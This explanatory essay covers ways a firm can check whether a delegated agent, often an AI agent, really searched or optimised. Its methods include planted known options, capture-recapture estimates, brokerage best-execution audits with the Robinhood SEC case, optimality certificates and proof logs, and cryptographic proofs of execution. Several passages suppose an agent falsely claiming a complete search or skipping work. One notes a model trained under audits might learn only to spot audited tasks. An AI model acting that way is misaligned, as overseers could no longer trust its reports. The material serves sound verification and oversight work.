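*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI screening for reviews in software engineering, recommends automating a decision only when all the screening runs agree, and sending the rest to a person. It also recommends checking a sample of the unanimous decisions, because a badly worded prompt can cause every run to make the same mistake. For the firm, that means re-checking a few of the venues that every run rejected.

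### Planting options the firm already knows

The firm can estimate coverage without pricing anything new. Before the search, it writes down ten qualifying venues that it knows from earlier bookings and keeps the list to itself. Afterwards, it checks the search log to see how many of them the agent examined. Someone who controls the catalogue can also insert options, as OverclaimBench planted defects in its files. Putting fake venues on a public booking site would be a bad idea, since other people might try to book them.

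If the agent examined seven of the ten, its estimated coverage is 70%, but with such a small sample the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Even if it had examined all ten, the interval would still extend down to 69%. With 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%, though few firms know 100 venues.

Planted options are much better at exposing a false claim of completeness. If an agent compared all 400 venues, it examined every planted one, so missing even one refutes its claim. If it examined only a random 10%, a single planted venue would expose it nine times in ten. An agent that examined 90% would be harder to catch, and ten planted venues would expose it about 65% of the time.

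The known venues have to resemble the unknown ones. A firm tends to remember large hotels near the station, which are also the easiest for an agent to find, so the estimate is likely to be too high. Including a church hall or two would help. It also helps if one known venue is a better deal than anything the firm expects the agent to propose. If the agent opened that venue's page and still recommended another, it found the better option and misjudged it.

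### Estimating what two searches both missed

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, also works on search results. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population the first batch contained.

Suppose one search finds 40 venues that cost less than $3,000, and a second, independent search finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second search found half of the venues that the first one found. If it also found half of all such venues, its 30 finds imply a total of 60. In general, with n₁ and n₂ finds and m in common, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

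N ≈ n₁n₂ / m = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

The two lists together contain 50 different venues, so about ten remain unseen. This estimate is rough, and any total from 50 to 70 would fit the data. If a venue's price doesn't affect whether a search finds it, there is about a one in six chance that the cheapest venue is among the unseen ten.

The calculation depends on the searches being independent, and two AI searches usually aren't. If another 40 cheap venues appear only on a site that blocks agents, both searches will miss them. The overlap won't change, so the estimate will still be 60 when the true total is 100. Running the same agent twice is the weakest check, and switching to a different model may not help, since different models make many of the same errors. It would be better to have a person do the second search using the city directory.

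The formula can also give too high a total. This would happen if one search mostly used the first booking site and the other mostly used the directory, because they would have few venues in common. In practice shared blind spots seem the bigger danger, so the firm should treat the estimate as a minimum. If the estimate is well above the number of venues found, the search isn't finished, but a match between the two figures is only weak evidence that the search is complete.

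### Auditing stockbrokers

Since 1968, US stockbrokers have had a duty to look for the best option. A customer who orders 100 shares lets the broker choose where to buy them, and sees one price but not what the shares would have cost in other markets. The broker is a human or corporate agent, but the customer has the same problem as the firm.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Its rule *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer's price is as favourable as possible under prevailing conditions. The number of markets checked is one factor in assessing diligence. The standard applies to the search, and brokers don't have to prove that no better price existed, which is probably sensible because such proof would be impossible.

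A broker that doesn't review every order must carry out a "regular and rigorous" review at least once a quarter, for each security and type of order. It must compare the prices it gets with those it could have got from competing markets, including markets it doesn't already use, and either change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. The broker keeps the duty even if it hands the order to another broker.

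Outsiders can test how well this works by sending the same order to several brokers at once, as Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) did in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*. They opened six accounts at five brokers and placed 85,000 market orders, which are orders to trade immediately at the going price, worth $16 million in total between December 2021 and June 2022. They drew 128 stocks to cover a range of prices, sizes, volatility and liquidity, and added a few popular ones. Most trades were for about $100. They sold each stock about half an hour after buying it, and randomised the time of day and which broker went first.

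They compared each price with the best publicly displayed prices. If buyers are offering $258.80 for a share and sellers are asking $258.90, the spread is ten cents. A customer who buys at $258.87 has saved three cents, or 30% of the spread. Saving 50% means trading at the midpoint. The results below exclude commissions, and the last column shows what trading firms paid the broker for sending them orders.

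| Account | Share of spread saved | Cost of buying and selling | Payment per 100 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 0.07% | 9.9 cents |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 0.20% | 18.0 cents |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | 0.23% | None |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 0.31% | 21.5 cents |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | 0.44% | Not available |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | 0.46% | None |

On a $1,000 purchase and sale, the best and worst accounts differ by about $3.90. Few customers would notice the difference, and none could have found it by studying their own trades.

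The payments in the last column don't seem to explain the differences in price. They give a broker a reason to accept worse prices for its customers, but Interactive Brokers Pro took no payment and had the worst prices. Schwarz and colleagues found that the trading firms gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. When TD Ameritrade and Robinhood sent an order to the same firm, TD Ameritrade's customer saved 22.5 percentage points more of the spread. The researchers have suggestive evidence that trading firms offer better prices to brokers whose customers are more profitable to trade against.

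This design's strength is that nobody has to know the best possible price. The tester only has to give several agents the same job at the same moment and compare the results. However, the comparison can't show whether even the best agent found the best price. TD Ameritrade did best among six accounts but might still have missed better prices elsewhere. A firm could run the same test by sending its venue request to three booking agents at once, but with only a handful of requests, the differences would mostly be due to luck.

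The duty to review also seems to have had less effect than hoped. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, analysed 150,000 trades and found that some trading firms stayed more expensive than others for the same broker's customers. Many brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, and some kept sending more to the expensive firms. In a simulation, choosing firms by past performance cut trading costs by 34%. So the comparison the rule requires would have been useful, but many brokers apparently either didn't make it properly or didn't act on it.

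### The Robinhood case

*In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a worse failure. Robinhood charged no commission and earned most of its revenue from trading firms that paid for its customers' orders. One of those firms told Robinhood that large brokers typically got their customers $4 in price savings for every $1 they took in payments. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse ratio, and explicitly offered to accept smaller savings for its customers in exchange for higher payments.

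Robinhood did have checks. A Best Execution Committee met at least monthly and saw that customers weren't getting much improvement on the displayed prices. From 2017, software also sent each order to whichever trading firm had given the best prices on that stock over the previous 30 days. But the software chose only among firms that had agreed to Robinhood's high payments, so customers would have done badly even if it had picked the best firm on its list every time.

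Until October 2018, the committee didn't compare Robinhood's prices with those of other brokers. That month, as staff began comparing them and found that Robinhood did worse on most measures, the company announced on its website that its execution quality "matches or beats what's found at other major brokerages". A fuller internal analysis in March 2019 confirmed the poor results, but the claim stayed on the website until June, when SEC examiners raised concerns about it.

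The SEC calculated that between October 2016 and June 2019 customers lost $34.1 million on certain orders, even after subtracting the commissions of about $5 an order they would have paid elsewhere. On orders of more than 500 shares, the average loss in price improvement was over $15. FINRA had already fined Robinhood $1.25 million for part of the same period. In its settlement with the SEC, Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement also required an independent consultant to ensure that Robinhood's procedures included regular comparisons with other brokers that accounted for the type and size of order.

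The SEC blamed Robinhood's prices largely on the payments, whereas Schwarz and colleagues found that payments don't explain the differences between brokers. Both can be right, because the SEC was describing one company with unusually high rates, several years before the experiment. The lesson for checking an agent is to compare results even when there is no sign of a conflict of interest, since looking only for payments from trading firms would have cleared Interactive Brokers Pro.

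Rule 5310 is still in force. The SEC formally withdrew its own proposed best-execution rule in June 2025 (SEC, *Regulation Best Execution*, 2025). In June 2026 it proposed repealing a separate rule that stops markets from trading at prices worse than the best price displayed elsewhere. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that changes could come in early 2027. If that rule were repealed, more would depend on each broker's own diligence.

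FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) takes the preliminary view that the text of Rule 5310 is still sound but that the guidance on it may need updating. It invited comments until 25 September. One of its questions is whether order-routing software with built-in best-execution logic should count as a review of every order. Robinhood's router is a good reason to say no, at least unless someone else checks which markets the software considers.

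### How often to audit, and who pays

Checking every booking costs too much, but an agent that knows some bookings will be checked may behave better on all of them. Suppose the firm uses a human booking agency that gains G each time it skips the search. The firm audits a share a of its bookings, each audit catches a skipped search with probability d, and the agency pays a penalty F when caught. Skipping the search doesn't pay if

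a × d × F ≥ G.

Say the agency saves $50 of staff time by pricing five venues instead of 40, and the firm audits one booking in 20. If the audit prices 59 random venues, and one venue on the list is better, it finds that venue about 15% of the time, so the penalty must be at least $6,667 to deter the shortcut. If the audit instead compares the agency's report with its records and catches the shortcut 90% of the time, $1,111 is enough. Checking whether the agency did the work therefore deters the shortcut with a much smaller penalty than looking for a better venue does. But if the contract allows only the refund of a $100 fee, the firm has to audit 56% of its bookings even with the better audit. It should choose them at random, because an agency that can predict the audits needs to work hard only on those bookings.

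The Robinhood figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. The SEC's order doesn't give Robinhood's gain from its poor prices, so this version assumes it equalled the customers' loss of $34.1 million. A $65 million penalty would then deter a broker only if it expected at least a 52% chance of being caught. If the chance were one in ten, the penalty would have to be $341 million. These figures only indicate the scale, because the real gain may have been larger or smaller and the $65 million also covered misleading statements.

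When the agent is an AI model, F has no obvious meaning. A model has no money to lose, and a fine after a bad booking won't change how it handles the next one. The penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change the model, its instructions or the software around it. Brokerage already works this way. FINRA reminds brokers that its rules apply to their use of generative AI as with any other tool, and since a broker can't transfer its duty, it remains responsible for what the model does. Robinhood paid a penalty for what its routing software did, and the SEC put the money into a fund for harmed investors.

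The closest equivalent to fining a model is penalising it during training. The same inequality should roughly apply, with reward in place of money. If the developer audits 5% of reports and catches 90% of the false ones it audits, the penalty would have to be at least about 22 times the reward the model gains from a false report. Training this way might teach the model to report honestly, or only to recognise the kinds of task that get audited.

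A firm that uses an agent to book a meeting room can't fine anyone or influence how the agent is trained. It can move its bookings to another provider, but that threat is weak unless other customers also run checks, because a provider loses little when only one firm in a thousand notices a problem.

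## Certificates that prove an option is optimal

Pricing 59 random venues can't rule out that a better one exists, but for some requests the agent can supply a certificate that proves no option is better. The firm can check this certificate without looking at the alternatives. This works when someone can write the options and the objective as a mathematical problem, as with routes, timetables and budgets. It is less useful for finding the cheapest venue, because no formula gives a hall's price before someone asks for a quote.

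### A proof that takes one line

Suppose the firm has an afternoon of its meeting to fill with workshops and talks. It values an hour of workshops at 3 points and an hour of talks at 2. The room is free for four hours and the workshop leader for three. Workshops cost $100 an hour, talks cost $300 an hour, and the firm can spend $600. If x is the hours of workshops and y the hours of talks, the agent has to

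maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4 (room), x + 3y ≤ 6 (money, in hundreds of dollars), x ≤ 3 (workshop leader), and x, y ≥ 0.

Mathematicians call this a *linear program*, because the objective and the constraints only add up fixed multiples of the variables. The agent proposes three hours of workshops and one hour of talks, worth 11 points. The firm can't try every other way to divide the afternoon, since there are infinitely many. But it can double the room constraint and add the workshop leader's:

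2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left side is the score, so no plan that meets the constraints can score more than 11. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each constraint. The firm doesn't need to know how the agent found them.

Finding the best multipliers is another linear program, called the *dual*. Let p, q and r be the multipliers for the room, the money and the workshop leader. The combined constraint must count each hour of workshops at 3 or more and each hour of talks at 2 or more, and its limit should be as low as possible:

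minimise 4p + 6q + 3r

subject to p + q + r ≥ 3, p + 3q ≥ 2, and p, q, r ≥ 0.

Any multipliers that meet these conditions give a limit that no plan can exceed, a fact known as *weak duality*. In general, the problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. If the multipliers w are not negative and satisfy wᵀA ≥ cᵀ, then

cᵀx ≤ wᵀAx ≤ wᵀb.

*Strong duality* is the further fact that if both programs have solutions that meet their constraints, some plan and some set of multipliers give exactly the same value. So whenever a linear program has a best plan, there is a certificate that proves it is best. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) points out that strong duality is the harder fact to prove, but that users don't need it. The firm only has to check the multipliers it was given.

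Multipliers that don't prove a plan optimal can still show how close it is to the best. Suppose the agent found only that tripling the room constraint gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and therefore 3x + 2y ≤ 12. A plan worth 12 might exist, but the firm knows its own plan is within one point of the best. If it set a tolerance of one point, it can accept the plan. The earlier argument that no venue could cost less than $2,500 gave the same kind of bound.

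### When choices come in whole numbers

Now suppose the budget falls to $500 and everyone insists on being hired for whole hours. The agent proposes three hours of workshops and no talks, worth 9 points. If the firm ignores the whole-hours rule, the best plan adds 40 minutes of talks and is worth 10⅓. Dropping a rule, called a *relaxation*, can only add options, so no plan that obeys the rule can beat 10⅓. Whole hours give whole-number scores, which lowers the limit to 10, but this doesn't rule out a plan worth 10, which would beat the agent's.

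*Branch and bound* settles the question by splitting it into cases. A plan has either no talks or at least one hour of them. With no talks, the score is 3x, which is at most 9. With at least one hour of talks,

3x + 2y = 3(x + 3y) − 7y ≤ 15 − 7 = 8.

Every plan belongs to one of these cases, so none beats 9. On a larger problem, a solver (software that does this automatically) keeps splitting cases until none could contain a better solution than the best one found. This may require millions of cases.

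As it works, the solver tracks its best solution so far and the limit that no solution can exceed. The difference between them is the *optimality gap*, usually given as a percentage of the solution's value. The gap was one point, or 11%, before the split above and zero afterwards. An agent that runs out of time can report the gap it reached, so the firm knows how much it could be missing. Solvers tend to report a solution as optimal once the gap is below a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01%, an "optimal" solution could still cost $100 too much on a $1 million freight contract.

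### Answers that come with evidence

The firm still has to trust that the solver calculated the gap correctly. McConnell and colleagues recommend *certifying algorithms*, which produce evidence with every answer that a much simpler program, the checker, can use to test the answer.

For example, the firm might want to split its guests between two rooms so that no two rivals share one. If this is possible, the room list is the evidence. If it isn't, the evidence is a ring of an odd number of guests, each a rival of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the rooms, which is impossible with an odd number. The checker only has to confirm that the number is odd and that all neighbours in the ring are rivals.

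McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 algorithms that produce a certificate with their answer. Two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, adopted this approach after finding a bug in their own software library. The approach suits AI agents well because a certificate is equally good evidence whether the agent used a careful method or made a lucky guess. The checker needs to see the whole problem, including any confidential prices, unless a cryptographic proof hides them.

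For whole-number problems, the evidence is a *proof log* that the solver writes as it works. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes how the solver SCIP writes one in a format called VIPR. The log contains the problem in exact arithmetic, the solution, the claimed bounds and a derivation. Each step must add up multiples of constraints, round a limit on whole numbers, or split the problem into cases and recombine them. The proof for the afternoon's timetable needed all three. SCIP's developers considered it impossible to prove that the whole solver is free of errors, but a checker is small enough to be proved correct, and one of the VIPR checkers has been.

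Proof logs catch real mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) used VeriPB, a proof-log format for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. The logs revealed nine occasions, across four problems, on which the leading commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported that it had found the optimum. Ordinary solvers round their numbers, which can cause such errors. SCIP's exact mode guards against rounding errors but also gave four wrong results, so answers computed with exact arithmetic still need to be checked.

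Writing the log is fast, but checking it can be slow. In the same experiments, logging added 10.7% to the median solving time, while the median check took almost six times as long as solving. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a median logging overhead of 19%. With ten hours and 64 GB of memory for each proof, the checker finished only 485 of 695 proofs, which is too slow for practical use according to the paper. SCIP's exact mode is also about ten times slower than its ordinary one, and its VIPR logs don't cover the first stage, in which SCIP simplifies the problem.

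Splitting a problem into parts can make the logs manageable. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) divided one case of a mathematical conjecture into 38 parts, whose logs took up 14 GB. The official checker checked them all in 33 minutes of processor time. A single log from an earlier, undivided run would have exceeded a terabyte. The VIPR logs don't prove that the 38 parts cover the whole case, so the researchers checked that separately.

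CakePB, a program that its developers have proved correct, can check VeriPB's proof logs. *PBLean* (2026) describes how to check them inside Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies the same kind of proof to planning, and an agent could use it to show that no better sequence of steps reaches a goal.

### The tour through 85,900 points

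The best-known large certificate is for a *travelling salesman problem*, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. The problem has 85,900 points and came from chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, according to *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. A heuristic, which finds good routes but proves nothing about them, found a tour of 142,382,641 units. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the full computation took more than 136 years of processor time. Since the heuristic could supply the tour, most of that time presumably went on proving that no shorter tour exists.

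The proof starts from a relaxation in which a tour may use fractions of a link, as long as the fractions at each point add up to two. Applegate and colleagues added 18,312 inequalities that every real tour satisfies. With suitable multipliers, these show that no tour is shorter than 142,381,678.19 units. This left a gap of about 963 units, or 0.0007%, so a solver set to stop within 0.01% would have stopped there. Branch and bound then split the problem into cases, and in every case the bound exceeded 142,382,640. Since all the lengths are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

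The certificate is an 8.1 MB compressed file. The checker has 6,646 lines of code and contains no solver for linear programs. It took 568.9 hours, or about 24 days, on one processor. The original computation used roughly 2,100 times as much processor time, though the machines may have differed in speed.

Checking the bounds for all the cases took only 70 seconds. Almost all the remaining time went to confirming that 826 unusual inequalities hold for every tour. Applegate and colleagues could have shortened this step by storing more proofs, but the file would have been much larger.

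### Why some answers may have no short proof

Computer scientists group yes-or-no questions by which answers have short proofs. A question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check. This means the certificate's length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. "Is there a tour under 1,000 km?" is in NP because the tour itself is the certificate. A question belongs to *coNP* if every "no" answer has such a certificate.

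Proving that an option is optimal means proving that no better option exists. For linear programs, duality provides a short proof. For tours through a set of points, nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short. Branch and bound can eventually prove that any optimal tour is optimal, but the number of cases it has to check can grow exponentially with the number of points.

Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, no format can provide a short certificate for every optimal tour. The tour question is among the hardest in NP, so short certificates for all its "no" answers would give short certificates for the "no" answers to every other question in NP, and NP and coNP would be the same.

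No one has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P, the set of questions a program can answer quickly, differs from NP. If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, and the checker could solve the problem quickly without help.

The limit applies to the worst cases as problems grow, so a particular problem can still have a manageable proof, as the 85,900-point problem did. A firm may also be able to get a short proof that a route is within 1% of the best when a proof that it is the best would be far too long.

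An *interactive proof* can sometimes replace a written one. A *verifier* asks a more powerful but untrusted *prover* a series of questions, many of them random, and a false claim almost certainly leads to a wrong answer. This works for every claim in coNP, including the claim that no shorter tour exists, but the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power.

### Checking a rule fitted to data

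Sometimes the option is a rule for making predictions, and only data can show how good it is. Suppose the firm wants to predict that a hall will be noisy if it is closer to a main road than some distance, and asks an agent to choose the distance. The agent proposes 150 metres, which gives the wrong prediction for 12% of halls. The firm can measure this error rate with a fresh random sample of halls, but the sample doesn't directly show whether another distance would do better.

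The agent can help by pointing out two groups of exceptions. Say 10% of all halls are noisy despite being more than 300 metres away, and another 10% are quiet despite being within 200 metres. Any cut-off up to 300 metres gets the first group wrong, and any cut-off above 300 gets the second group wrong. Every cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 10% of halls, so the agent's is within two percentage points of the best. To check this, the firm only has to use its own sample to estimate the size of each group and the error rate of the agent's cut-off.

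*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) constructs classes of rules for which this kind of check needs less data than finding a nearly best rule. For these classes, finding such a rule takes data in proportion to the class's complexity, d, while checking one takes data roughly in proportion to √d. When d is 10,000, checking needs about a hundredth as much data, ignoring constants that can be large. This is possible because testing whether a stated pattern is right takes less data than learning the pattern. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that checking a rule and testing a stated pattern are closely related more generally.

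Goldwasser and her co-authors also found a class of rules for which checking takes almost as much data as learning, so for those rules the firm might as well fit the rule again without the agent. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) provides protocols that let checking use less data than learning for several other classes, but this is not guaranteed in general. The firm also has to collect the data for the check independently, because an agent that supplied the sample could choose halls where its rule does well.

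### A certificate covers only the problem as written

Suppose the agent mistypes the cost of talks as $100 an hour. With the $600 budget, it still proposes three hours of workshops and one of talks, which happens to be right. With the $500 budget, it proposes the same plan, which actually costs $600. The multipliers 2, 0 and 1 still prove that the plan is optimal for the problem the agent wrote down.

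Language models make such mistakes fairly often. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write solver programs for 561 problems described in words. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of the programs, and 338 of those solutions (7.3%) had the wrong value. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.2% for the much smaller Qwen 3 32B.

These figures include only errors that changed the optimal value, so they would not have counted the mistyped cost when the budget was $600. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared the mathematics that language models wrote for 3,034 problems with the code they wrote to solve them. Before any repairs, the two matched in only 43.2% of outputs. Automatic repair raised this to 88.2%, made up of 40.2% that gave the right answer and 48% that gave a wrong one. A language model asked to check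 the formulation can also approve a wrong one. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes cases in which a check passed because it relied on the same misreading of the request as the formulation.

Complicated requests are much harder to state correctly. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a test that combined many requirements. In that test, DeepSeek-V3.2's programs produced a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but stated the problem correctly only 0.5% of the time. A delivery network might be that difficult to state, though an afternoon's timetable is far easier.

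Some errors show up when the firm changes a number and solves again. Raising the budget from $500 to $600 can't lower the best score, because the firm can still afford every plan it could before. If the score falls, the formulation is wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) describes a set of such tests that needs about 25 very quick solver runs. The tests flagged none of the correct formulations and caught 56.1% of core errors. But a cost entered at a third of its true value, like the fee for talks, can still pass every test that changes one number at a time.

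Errors made after the request has been stated as a mathematical problem are easier to rule out. Agents often rewrite the problem to make it faster to solve, and may drop a constraint when they do. In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check a certificate showing that any solution to either version can be converted into a solution to the other that is at least as good, so both versions have the same best value. Their checker accepted certificates for rewritten versions of all 240 problems in a standard collection, with a median time of 0.312 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. But the checker takes the original mathematical problem as given, so someone still has to compare that problem with the request.

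The firm can do part of this by hand. Adding up the real cost of the proposed plan takes a minute and would reveal the $100 fee, but it wouldn't reveal the opposite mistake. If the agent had entered talks at $500 an hour, with the $600 budget and no whole-hours rule, it would have proposed three hours of workshops and 36 minutes of talks. That plan really costs well under the budget, but it is worth only 10.2 points. To catch this kind of error, the firm should also give the agent's program a plan it knows is allowed, such as three hours of workshops and one of talks, and see whether the program rejects it.

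## Cryptographic proof that the search was carried out

The firm can't get a certificate for Harbour Hall like the one for its timetable, so it has to rely on the search log. If the agent runs on the firm's computer, the firm's software writes the log. If a booking company runs the agent, that company also keeps the log and could list pages the agent never opened. *Verifiable computation* addresses this problem. A prover runs a stated program on stated inputs and returns the output with a short proof that the output is correct. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the program.

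### How a short proof can cover a long computation

A proof system is *sound* if a dishonest prover has almost no chance of making the verifier accept a false statement. The best-known kind of short proof is the SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) sets out its properties. "Succinct" means the proof's size and checking time grow much more slowly than the computation. "Non-interactive" means the prover sends the proof in one message, without answering questions. "Argument" means soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Some SNARKs are also *zero-knowledge*, so they reveal nothing except that the statement is true.

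Angel and colleagues give the example of a program that cubes a number, adds 3 and divides 30 by the result. For the input 3, the prover writes down the intermediate values 9 and 27 and the answer 1, and claims that

3 × 3 = 9, 9 × 3 = 27, and 1 × (27 + 3) = 30.

The division has become a multiplication, which is easier to check. A real program produces millions or billions of such equations, too many for the verifier to read. So the prover encodes all the values as polynomials and publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to them. Two polynomials built from the values are identical exactly when every equation holds.

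Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so testing them at one random point almost always exposes a difference. If d is about a million (2²⁰) and the point is chosen from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴. The prover has to calculate the random point from its own fingerprint, which stops it from choosing values to suit the point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models with a similar chance of error, about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

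A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, replaces this mathematics with hardware: a sealed-off part of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a program in a TEE takes at most 1.3 times as long as an ordinary run. The firm has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the seal, and attackers have extracted secret keys from such chips before. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the technology company noze, says that Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the booking company, which the firm doesn't trust, may have the chip in its own building.

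*Refereed re-execution* has two servers run the same program. Each saves a fingerprint of the program's state after every step. If their answers differ, a referee compares their fingerprints at the halfway point. If those match, the disagreement arose later, and otherwise it arose earlier. Each comparison halves the range, so about 20 comparisons can find the first disputed step in a run of a million. The referee then repeats that one step to see which server is wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to AI models.

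| Method | What the firm has to trust | Cost compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| SNARK | The cryptography | About 40 to 100 times for a language model in late 2026 |
| TEE | The chip's maker and its seal | Up to 1.3 times |
| Refereed re-execution | At least one of the two servers | Two runs, plus any dispute |

Re-execution also requires two honest servers to get exactly the same result. Language model outputs often differ between runs, because the way a server groups its requests causes small rounding differences. These can change a word, which can alter everything after it. Web pages change too, so both servers would have to work from the same saved copies.

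### Proving that a page came from a site

A saved web page proves little to anyone who didn't download it. When an agent connects to a booking site, the two encrypt their messages with shared keys, using a protocol called TLS. This assures the agent that the page came from the site. But whoever runs the agent also has the keys, so they could have written the page themselves.

A *web proof* uses a third party, called a notary, that holds part of the keys. The agent's host (whoever runs the agent's software) and the notary must cooperate to complete the session, but only the host can read it. Afterwards the notary signs a fingerprint of the whole exchange. The host can then show the firm any part of the page, and the firm can check that part against the notary's signature. The booking site doesn't have to change anything or know that a notary is involved.

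Grigor and colleagues use web proofs in VET, a framework for checking an agent that runs on someone else's computer. A published document lists the agent's model and tools, with the keys for checking each one. They assume that the host may swap the model, alter its inputs, invent outputs or hold results back. They also assume that the outside websites and model providers behave correctly, and that neither these parties nor the notary collude with the host. If the booking company both runs the agent and serves the pages, this second assumption fails, and the web proof shows only that the company sent itself a page.

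Grigor and colleagues say that a call with a notary typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. That is fair for a whole session but not for later messages. A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, the time rose from 2.5 seconds for the first message to 6.6 for the 32nd, because each message repeats the entire conversation so far. All 32 rounds took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls. For the smaller of two fast Mistral models, the 32nd message took almost eight times as long as a direct call.

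Download size may be a bigger obstacle than speed for a venue search. The public notary in these tests accepted at most 16 KB of downloads per session, and the notaries Grigor and colleagues ran themselves accepted 64 KB. Many booking pages are larger than that, so the agent might have to notarise only the price data behind the page.

To demonstrate the framework, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It collects prices from CoinGecko and prediction market odds from Polymarket, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to do, and trades on the exchange CoW Swap. The market data is public, so it passes through a TEE that attests to it. The calls to Claude contain a secret access key and possibly a private prompt, so VeriTrade uses web proofs for those. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 when a TEE handled the calls to Claude as well.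 Anyone can check that the declared agent made each trade, but the proofs provide no evidence that a trade was a good idea.

The firm can confirm Harbour Hall's quote by phone, so it doesn't need a web proof for that. A web proof is more useful for the 39 venues that the agent priced and rejected, because calling them all would be tedious. It shows that a page quoted $2,900, though the site may have quoted someone else $2,400. VET also doesn't guarantee that the page is current, so a host could submit Monday's price after it had changed on Wednesday. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding secure timestamps, which would suit a request with a Thursday deadline.

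### Proving that nothing in a catalogue is cheaper

Web proofs authenticate what the agent found, but they can't show that it found everything. A catalogue's publisher can make that provable by organising and signing the catalogue in the right way.

The method uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a good hash function. Suppose the city directory sorts its 400 venues by total price and adds a dummy entry of $0 at the start and an impossibly expensive one at the end. It then adds blanks to bring the 402 entries up to 512, the size of the tree it will build. It takes the fingerprint of every entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair and repeats the pairing until only one is left, called the root. This takes nine rounds, because 512 is 2⁹.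 The directory signs the root.

To prove that Harbour Hall is on the list, the agent supplies the hall's entry and nine hashes totalling 288 bytes, one for the other half of each pair on the way up to the root. The firm recomputes the nine pairings and compares the result with the signed root. It can also work out Harbour Hall's exact position on the list from whether the hall's side is on the left or the right in each pairing.

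The agent can now prove that no listed venue is cheaper. It shows that the $0 dummy is at position 0 and Harbour Hall is at position 1, using nine hashes for each. Because the list is sorted by price, a hall at $2,450 would come between them and push Harbour Hall to position 2 or later. The firm can therefore check the claim without seeing the other 399 venues.

But the directory can't sort by each customer's own formula, and the firm's formula includes the walk from the station. Suppose the directory sorts by hire fee instead. Lunch for 30 costs at least $600, so any hall with a fee of $2,000 or more must total at least $2,600, which is Harbour Hall's total. The agent therefore reveals every entry from the dummy through the first hall with a fee of $2,000 or more. If that makes 24 consecutive entries, five more hashes connect them all to the root. The firm then has to compare 22 halls, including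 Harbour Hall, instead of 400.

The agent can't sign the catalogue, since it could leave out whatever it had missed. Individual venues can sign their own prices, but their signatures don't show that the list is complete. Whoever compiles the list has to sign it, and the firm has to trust that signer to include every venue and sort correctly. A dishonest directory could also show different lists to different customers. Publishing each day's root makes this riskier for the directory, because customers can compare roots and a venue can check that its own entry is there. The web already has a system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, for the certificates that identify websites. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) credits it with making certificate issuers publicly auditable by combining hash trees with the sharing of records between observers.

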